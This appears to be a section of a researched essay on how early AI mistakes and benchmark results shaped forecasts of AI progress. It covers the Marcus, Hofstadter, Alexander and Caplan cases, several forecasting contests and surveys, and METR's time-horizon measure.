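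*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that people tend to overestimate AI systems unless their first experiences reveal weaknesses, in which case they underestimate them. It also reports that high expectations lead to a worse opinion of a system that fails to meet them. A person who expects near-perfection and then turns against a machine after two mistakes is reacting to a disappointment, much as sponsors did in the 1960s. The same mistakes might not have had that effect on someone who expected less.

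### From present accuracy to future capability

These experiments measured trust, choices, engagement and estimates of how well a system performs now, but not what participants expected machines to be able to do in five or twenty years. A person can distrust a classifier today and still expect its successor to be excellent. It is plausible that a low opinion of the present system leads people to predict a later date for a better one, given how people predicted a student teacher's career from one lesson, but these experiments did not test that link.

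Most participants were also students or members of the public with no special knowledge of AI, and the rest were experts on insects or military matters. AI researchers see far more of a system's failures than other people do, which could strengthen a bad impression, but they also see failures disappear from one version to the next. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether an impression survives for years, as it would have to in order to affect forecasts throughout a career.

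An experiment on how early poor demonstrations shape expert forecasts would need AI researchers as participants. Experimenters would randomly assign each participant to see either a new system's worst results first or its later, better results first. After seeing the same complete record, all participants would estimate the date by which such systems would reach a specific standard. Any gap between the two groups' dates would directly measure anchoring.

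## Predictions made from the mistakes of early language and image models, 2019–2026

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Over the next few years, several well-known people asked weak language models questions, published the answers and drew conclusions from them. Newer models were then given the same tests. These cases cannot show how common such mistaken predictions are, because writers are more likely to retell a prediction that failed within months than one that nobody had reason to revisit.

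### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, published a set of GPT-2's mistakes in January 2020. For example, he asked how many trophies there would be if someone put two on a table and then added another, and the model answered five.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times as large. Marcus tested it that summer with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had evaluated Cyc. Marcus and Davis (2020) complained that OpenAI had put off their requests for research access while giving it freely to the media. A colleague ran the questions for them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 wrote grammatical and even idiomatic English, but that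 its comprehension of the world was "often seriously off", so nobody could really trust its output.

Davis put all of the more than 150 questions online, including the slightly less than half that GPT-3 got right. He warned that they had chosen questions they expected to be hard, so the score did not estimate how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited these lists. GPT-3 had already avoided most of GPT-2's mistakes, and a newer version avoided most of those GPT-3 made in 2020. One question was about somebody who stirs sour lemonade with a cigarette. The 2020 model's answer was an irrelevant story about a cremation association. In the newer version's answer, the ash made the drink even more bitter and the person poured it away, which is sensible apart from confusing bitter with sour.

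Alexander replied to Marcus that a model's failure at reasoning today does not show that models will fail at it in the future. According to *Douglas Hofstadter*, a page in an unofficial wiki of Alexander's blog, he gave a 97 percent chance that before 2030 somebody would produce a language model that even Marcus admitted was significantly better. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Marcus called it both amazing and a failure. Alexander's forecast was cautious, but the published lists of mistakes gave no reason to expect even that much improvement.

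### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), described in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (June 2022) some absurd questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. They asked when Egypt had been carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave a date in October 2017.

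Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and inferred that GPT-3 had no concepts, only a huge amount of absorbed text. He thought most users never discovered this because they asked easy questions. But he allowed that a system combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise absurd questions. He estimated that machine consciousness was "at least decades" away, but asked readers not to hold him to it.

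Rictic, a LessWrong contributor, answered Hofstadter in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Rictic told GPT-3 in the prompt that some questions might be nonsense and to answer those with "yo be real", and it then rejected Hofstadter's questions. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and set-up that get the best performance from a system, and Hofstadter's had been poor. A model that continues text tends to follow a series of straight answers with another straight answer. One commenter doubted this explanation, since people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time.

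Rictic's experiment refutes the claim that GPT-3 had no way to tell these questions from sensible ones. It does not show that GPT-3 was reliable, because the model needed a warning that a person would not need before objecting to a question about moving Egypt. The next year, a commenter on *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* tried some of the questions on GPT-4, which answered them correctly. That was a casual check, and the questions had already been public for a year. A leading model in 2026 would have no trouble with them.

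In June 2023 Hofstadter told the game designer Amy Jo Kim, in her podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He now thought it misleading to call the output of such systems meaningless. He also feared that the systems would soon be far more intelligent than people. Asked what he meant by soon, he said part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

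He still noticed mistakes, and mentioned a recent "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n = 1. A year earlier he might have published it as another sign that the model was hollow. In 2023 he added that such nonsense was becoming rarer and that most of the output was coherent, so he was now considering the rate of improvement as well as the mistake.

Hofstadter also explained his old expectations. He had learned to program around 1960, when the slightest typing error ruined a program, and he "grew up with a certain feeling" about what computers could do. Making such rigid machines behave fluidly seemed to him hundreds of years away. This is the clearest case so far of an expert tracing his own pessimism to the poor machines he first used, though he was recalling them more than sixty years later and they were not his only reason. He also believed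 that minds were enormously complex, and was astonished that anything deep could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

Other programs besides GPT-4 contributed to Hofstadter's reversal. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, partly because the psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that top-level play needed a general ability to recognise patterns. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997, and he told Kim that Go and translation programs had also shaken him. The essayist Gwern Branwen writes in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. If so, his confident 2022 essay left out some of what he thought, and he changed his mind more slowly than it appeared.

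### Alexander's bet on image models

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, appeared in April 2022. It was good at style but had trouble with composition. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, it would draw coloured shapes but mix up their colours and positions. Alexander had the same problem when he tried to design stained-glass windows with it, and he guessed that a few months of further research would fix most of it.

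A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the mistakes came from the lack of any internal model of the world, and that really solving the problem might take human-level AI. He and Alexander bet $100 on five scenes, including a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model given ten attempts at each scene got every detail right at least once for three of the five. Robots could replace the people in the scenes, because some companies did not let their models draw people.

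In September 2022 Alexander obtained pictures from Google's model Imagen and announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. Vitor and many readers replied that details were still wrong. The head of a data-labelling company showed the pictures to his professional raters, who also ruled against Alexander, who then withdrew his claim. In 2025 the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o finally produced pictures that met the terms, and Branwen, the judge the two had chosen, agreed that Alexander had won.

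That generator came out in March 2025, 33 months after the bet and about two months before the deadline. Alexander was right that it would arrive by the deadline, but his guess of a few months was far too optimistic. He also announced success too early, which is the opposite of a sceptic's mistake. He counted a clear improvement as success, although the bet was about the details that still needed fixing.

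The result does not show why DALL-E 2 had failed. DALL-E 2 read the description with a network trained to match captions to pictures. Such a network can usually find the right picture from the objects in it, so it has little need to learn which object is on top of which. Imagen used a language model for this step, and GPT-4o's generator was part of a larger model that handled both text and images. Alexander had expected larger models with better language skills to be enough. Those changes probably explain much of the improvement, but the designs changed as well. Vitor was right that DALL-E 2 was missing something important, but overestimated how hard it would be to add. Leading image models now routinely draw scenes of this kind.

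### Caplan's economics midterm

In late 2022 the economist Alex Tabarrok told his colleague Bryan Caplan that AI could already beat most of their students at George Mason University. Caplan tested this with his latest midterm in labour economics, after predicting a C−. As reported by Caplan, in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, the program scored 31 out of 100. He concluded that it was worse than most of his students and that enthusiasts were probably picking out its best answers. (DALL-E had also failed to draw simple panels for his next graphic novel.)

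Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was surprised by this reaction. He pointed out that ten years earlier a program usually could not give a coherent answer to an economics question, so a D was remarkable progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten.

In *AI Bet!*, Caplan published the terms of a bet Barnett offered. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair.

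Caplan said he bet on the base rate, since he thought at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. One reader objected that somebody who always applies this rule will be right 95 percent of the time but miss every technology that matters. The rule also doesn't directly apply to the bet, which was about how fast exam scores would rise rather than whether AI would live up to its promoters' claims.

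OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had separately marked another set of GPT-4's answers, trying to imitate Caplan's strictness, and gave them 66, also an A.

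GPT-4's improvement over ChatGPT was uneven. It got full marks on both questions about what a named author had argued, and 17 out of 20 on the minimum wage, where ChatGPT had got 6. It got only 3 out of 10, up from ChatGPT's 0, on whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages if their work gets no better. Caplan's answer is that wages rise, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics without changing demand.

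Caplan, who compared himself to doubting Thomas, suspected that his own blog post had got into GPT-4's training data. To check, he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a new course that had no past exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reports giving it 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

He also described the progress he had been expecting, which forecasters seldom do after a miss. A C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029 would not have surprised him. If each of six exams has a 50 percent chance of an A, independently, the chance of at least five As is

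(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

so Caplan would have won the bet about 89 percent of the time. After GPT-4 he put his chances at 10 to 15 percent, which corresponds to a roughly 90 percent chance of an A on each exam. He wrote that base rates had clearly failed him. That is a very large change of mind from one result, and a reasonable one, since the result was two grades above what he had thought likely that year. He did not concede, and the deadline is still more than two years away, but undergraduate exams like his are now easy for leading models and it would be very surprising if Barnett lost.

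The D's influence on the original forecast is less clear. Caplan's prediction of a C− shows that he was sceptical before the test, and his argument about overpromising did not depend on the result. But he later wrote that he had bet publicly because the performance fell so far short of the hype. That sounds partly like disappointment that the model had not lived up to Tabarrok's claim. Neither man seems to have known that the better model already existed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so Caplan was judging the state of the art from a weaker model.

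Barnett, who had the better argument about progress, underestimated it too. In 2022, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu did so in December.

Other economics exams would have given a different starting point. *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics* (Geerling, Mateer and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT ranked in the 91st percentile of students for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics on a standard multiple-choice test. Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester used questions from his own final exams. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics* he gave ChatGPT 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 only 4, and wrote that his students could stop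 worrying about the value of their skills. Someone who had seen only his exam would have thought GPT-4 was hardly an improvement.

### What a list of errors leaves out

Nearly all the mistakes these people reported were real. But a list of errors shows how well a system performs at the time, and a forecast also needs a rate of improvement and some reason to think that the method itself causes the errors.

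A list of mistakes can give a false picture of a model's ability if it leaves out the successes. A critic who wants ten ridiculous answers to publish would have to ask about 20 questions if the model gets half of them wrong, and about 500 if it gets one in fifty wrong, but the two articles would look much the same. Hofstadter printed only mistakes, while Davis published the successes too and Caplan graded a complete exam.

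Caplan had only one score from which to judge how fast the models were improving. He could have got more in an afternoon by testing GPT-2 and several versions of GPT-3, which were available in January 2023. They would probably have done much worse than ChatGPT, and a series of low but rising marks would have been a better basis for a six-year bet than a single D, although he could not have predicted from it that an A was two months away.

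Finding out whether an error comes from the method is harder. Changing the prompt was enough to stop GPT-3 from answering nonsense questions, and a newer model of the same general kind corrected most of the mistakes on Caplan's exam, so the method caused neither problem. Minsky and Papert did trace an error to the method, with their proof about perceptrons and connected figures. Vitor also blamed the method when he claimed that a model of the world was missing, but he had no such proof, and people disagree about what would count as having a world model.

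### Failures that lasted

Some predictions of continuing failure did come true. In December 2022, before GPT-4's release, Marcus predicted that it would still make stupid errors, reason unreliably about the physical world and mathematics, and often state invented facts fluently. He was right on all of these, and OpenAI warned at the release that GPT-4 was not fully reliable. In March 2024 he predicted that nobody would find a robust way to stop models from inventing facts that year, and nobody did. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of filings in which lawyers or litigants cited cases that a language model had made up.

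Marcus's predictions were easier to get right than they look, because he did not say how often the errors would occur. GPT-4 could have made half as many mistakes as GPT-3, or a tenth as many, and still fitted his description. His March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" did make a claim about the rate of progress, but GPT-4 appeared a year later.

There is now a better argument for expecting models to keep inventing some facts. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech pointed out that most tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so training towards high scores encourages guessing. The argument implies a remedy, which is to deduct marks for confident errors. It also suggests that at least part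 of the problem comes from how companies train and test language models, and might not be permanent.

Some narrower errors have also persisted in later models. Caplan marked GPT-4 down for confusing a change in demand with a change in the quantity demanded, which a price change alone can cause. More than a year later, an economist writing for Econlib found that OpenAI's o1 made a similar error. Even after repeated hints, it answered that the quantity demanded had fallen and the quantity supplied had risen while the market stayed in equilibrium, where the two must be equal. The economist acknowledged that he might have used the wrong AI or an unusually tricky question.

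Marcus still holds in 2026 that language models lack a stable understanding of the world, and that reliable AI will need explicit symbolic reasoning as well as neural networks. Correcting the grape-juice answer does not refute this, because he can point to newer errors. But a critic who can always replace old examples with new ones needs to say what result would change his mind. Companies have also given language models tools such as calculators and program code, which makes it harder to tell who is right. Marcus counts those systems as support for his view, while his opponents can point out that a neural network decides when to use the tools.

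Caplan has also moved to a different claim. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. His bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, depends on world output rather than exam results. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Fourfold growth in twenty years would take about 7.2 percent a year. The bet is worth taking for Caplan only if he thinks Karnofsky has less than a one-in-six chance of winning.

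Marcus's own bet will end much sooner. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing a prize-worthy book, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

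## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results, 2016–2026

Contests and surveys give a fairer sample of forecasts than famous cases such as Caplan's midterm, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and someone later scores all the answers. Many questions concern benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters see a starting score and predict a later one, so we can check whether their predictions stayed too close to the starting score.

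A rough measure is the share of the real gain that forecasters expected:

g = (forecast − starting score) / (result − starting score)

If a score rises from 20 to 60 and the forecast was 40, g is 0.5. A perfect forecast has a g of 1, and a forecast of too much progress has a g above 1. A low g is not the same as a high anchoring weight w, because g doesn't measure what the evidence supported when people made the forecast.

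### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, with no list of answers to choose from. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and identify pictures that someone had altered to mislead them. Between 60 and 70 people took part. These were their forecasts for 30 June 2022 and the results:

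| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 points, but it rose by 43.4, so g, the expected gain divided by the actual gain, is 0.13. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent when researchers introduced the benchmark in 2020. Measured from that score, g is 0.56, and it would be lower if scores improved before the contest. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent probability ranges. However, forecasters overestimated progress on the altered pictures.

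The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended on the timing of one publication. Google published the record result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June, the forecast's target date. The previous record was around 7 percent, so if Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too optimistic, particularly in predicting 52 percent on MATH by 2025. He also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

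Forecasters had reason to expect slow progress. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. Minerva was a large model, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning in steps, and gave the answer it reached most often in many attempts. People who expected little from size alone may have been right and still have underestimated how soon someone would combine these methods.

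Forecasts for the following year were much better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results for 30 June 2023, which were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt had published in July 2022, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and receive a score, was slightly better than his.

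Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2. Forecasters on both Hypermind and Metaculus could have known about the previous year's surprise, but only those on Metaculus seem to have changed their expectations enough.

### The persuasion tournament

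The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people took part over four months, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions) and 89 were experts on particular risks. The institute later reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts in four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that would persuade others.

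The tournament covered MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55 percent. Most of them were unaware of Minerva, which had already scored over 50 percent. They later raised their forecasts, but Steinhardt judged in 2023 that the new forecasts were probably still too low. The AI experts' median was 80 percent, almost the same as his own. He thought they had done better than the superforecasters but were overconfident, because they gave little probability to very high scores. He noted that some of them may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

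Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world competition for high-school students, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

An event with a probability of 8.6 percent should happen about one time in twelve, so this result alone does not prove that the experts reasoned badly. Their forecast is also hard to explain as anchoring on a poor Olympiad score, because no AI system had yet attempted a complete Olympiad in 2022. They could have relied on a general impression that machines were bad at mathematics, which the MATH results before Minerva would have supported.

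### Time horizons in 2026

A percentage score stops at 100, so it says little about systems that answer nearly everything correctly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with no fixed upper limit. Its researchers find out how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, then record which tasks a model completes. The chance of success usually falls as the human time rises, and they fit a curve to it. In a simple form, the curve is

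P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs and k controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. For an 80 percent chance, (t/h)ᵏ must equal 1/4, which gives t = h / 4^(1/k). An invented model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a k of 2/3 would have an 80 percent horizon of 12/8, or 1.5 hours. The horizon describes the length of the task for a person, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

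Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others to forecast AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's early forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed widely with each other. Differences between them accounted for about half the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

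In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

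The correct answer is the highest figure of the year, so it cannot be lower than the new record. The public's median forecast is already too low. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above the record with more than seven months left, and more capable models have come out since, so it will probably be too low as well.

Still, the experts don't seem to have just repeated the starting value. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December takes about 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. METR's first paper on the measure found almost the same rate for models from 2019 to early 2025, although the most recent models had improved faster. An expert who extended the whole series would therefore have given roughly the median answer without anchoring on 1.5 hours.

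The same experts were much more cautious about later years. Their median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, so if doublings continued every seven months, a model would get there in September 2027. The experts could not have got 2030 by extending that trend, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

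In January 2026, Cotra (2026), who researches AI forecasting, predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, so she expected a doubling about every five months. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. It may be hard to score exactly, because METR needed new, longer tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

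The institute's panel could eventually show whether experts change their forecasts too slowly. Forecasters who use all their evidence cannot predict whether their next revision will be up or down, so a group that raises its forecasts in survey after survey is probably updating too slowly. In 2026 the panel repeated one of its questions for the first time, nine months after the original. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by importance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single increase could be a sensible response to nine months of news, so several more rounds are needed to detect slow updating.

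### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters on Metaculus did not generally underestimate AI progress, which is evidence against the idea that poor early scores generally hold forecasts down. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the site that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. He then examined a tournament with prize money, in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias in either direction across those 69 questions.

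Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Results were better than the median forecast on 20 of the 32 benchmark questions and lower than it on 15 of the 17 questions about numbers of papers. Prieto warns that some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. Many of the world's fastest supercomputers, for instance, mostly run scientific simulations.

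Some of the benchmark errors look like anchoring. Forecasters' median prediction for the June 2021 record on PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling the parts of a photograph, was 58.95 percent. A team then published a result of 60.5 percent, which was unsurprising given several years of steady improvement. Prieto suspected that forecasters had drifted towards the existing record during months without new results. If so, the anchor that lowered their forecasts was the best score so far on a mature benchmark rather than a poor first attempt.

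Other forecasts were too high. The median forecast for February 2023 was that the best score on the video game Montezuma's Revenge by a program with no built-in knowledge of the game would be about 1.5 million points, but the record stayed at 43,791. Forecasters also expected researchers to post nearly 9,600 new papers on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, apparently because they assumed that exponential growth would continue. Researchers posted fewer than 8,100.

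Forecasters in a later survey also expected faster progress, and this time they were mostly right. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, made between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the organisers. On the first benchmark below, which uses machine-learning problems, 1 is the score of a strong reference solution. Scores on the others are percentages.

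| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | 1.27 |
| Cybench, computer security | 35 | 62 | 82 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.98 |

Forecasters were most accurate on machine-learning research and mathematics, although scores on the mathematics benchmark had started at only 2 percent. They overestimated progress only on software repairs. Some had argued that such tasks suited the new reasoning models, and others that companies were competing hard for high scores.

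Faulty problems in the benchmark may have kept the software score down. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of those audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so even a perfect program might have scored no more than about 84 percent, below the forecast of 88. Epoch AI had earlier doubted this explanation, because estimates at the time suggested that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty.

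The ranges that people gave for the five benchmarks were also about right. Their 80 percent confidence intervals contained the result 81 percent of the time on average. For the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58 percent of the intervals contained the result. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

These respondents were not typical experts. Most had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They might have been less influenced by poor early results, or they might have started with expectations that happened to fit the results in 2025. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than the rest, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

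Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers and found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was far too low. She had multiplied the organisers' starting figure by the growth she expected. That figure was about $4.7 billion, but it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total in December was nearer $6.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the same growth to the correct figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, still too low.

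A wrong starting figure also affected the computer-security forecast. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, without knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45 percent. Respondents predicted 62 percent, 27 points above the figure they were given. If they had added 27 points to 45 instead, they would have predicted 72 percent and halved their error. This is not anchoring, because a forecaster who trusts the organisers has good reason to start from the figure they supply.

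### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) compared the researchers' median predictions with what had happened by then. Six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six were late. The researchers had predicted 2023 for the history essay, and he judged that AI had managed it that year.

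This impressive record covered only the milestones that had come due by 2023. Researchers in 2016 did not expect AI to prove theorems publishable in the best mathematics journals until 2066. In mid-2026 Cotra at first decided that AI could get a paper into such a journal, but on reflection she found the case more ambiguous. If her first judgment was nearly right, the 2016 forecast was about forty years too late, a much larger error than any among the milestones Alexander could check.

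Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with new people. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had arrived before the median date and none after it. This is limited evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic, because the earliest median date in the second survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The forecast ranges provide better evidence. Eight of the 32 milestones arrived before the date by which respondents had given them only a 10 percent chance of arriving. Well-judged forecasts should produce about three such early arrivals, even over a much longer period.

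Some of the eight were strange errors. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected this milestone in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that Grace would not ask about something that had already happened. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that, according to judges, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years.

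One explanation is that researchers tended to say hard tasks were about the same number of years away whenever they were asked. A forecast of six years made in 2016 gives a date of 2022, and the same forecast made in 2022 gives 2028, however much the machines have improved. Alexander found that the median milestone moved three years later between the surveys, which were six years apart, so the forecasts fit this pattern only partly. The longest forecasts, however, moved earlier. The date for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for matching the best students in a famous American mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027.

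Respondents were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order was only 0.1 or 0.2. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds first, but it still could not in 2023. Errors like this could come from assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines, but they could also come from guessing.

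### Seniority and question wording

Researchers with long careers have lived through more disappointments. If these still affect their forecasts, they should give later dates for human-level machine intelligence than their younger colleagues. Grace and her colleagues checked this in their published analysis of the 2016 survey and found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date a researcher gave. Region of origin mattered much more, with Asian researchers expecting human-level machines in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

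This is evidence against a large lasting effect, although a small one could easily go undetected in a few hundred answers. Seniority is also a poor measure of disappointment. A researcher with twenty years' experience in 2016 started in 1996, well after the market for expert systems collapsed, and saw neural networks go from unfashionable to dominant. The most discouraged researchers may also have left the field, leaving veterans who were unusually hopeful. A better test would follow the same people before and after a failure.

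In the 2025 survey, Binksmith and colleagues compared forecasts by experience. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of early poor demonstrations, because 80 percent of the respondents who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less.

Wording had a far larger effect than anyone has shown for seniority. In 2016 Grace asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2061. Grace asked others about particular jobs first, then about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median answer was 2138. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 77 years later. In a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, the two medians were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

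An expert whose answer can move by seventy years with the wording of the question probably doesn't have a firm date in mind. The first wording produced an answer of 45 years, close to the rough median of a little over forty years in Michie's 1972 survey. That similarity is weak evidence of a fixed impression passed down from the field's early failures, because the second wording would have suggested a completely different account of how expert opinion developed.

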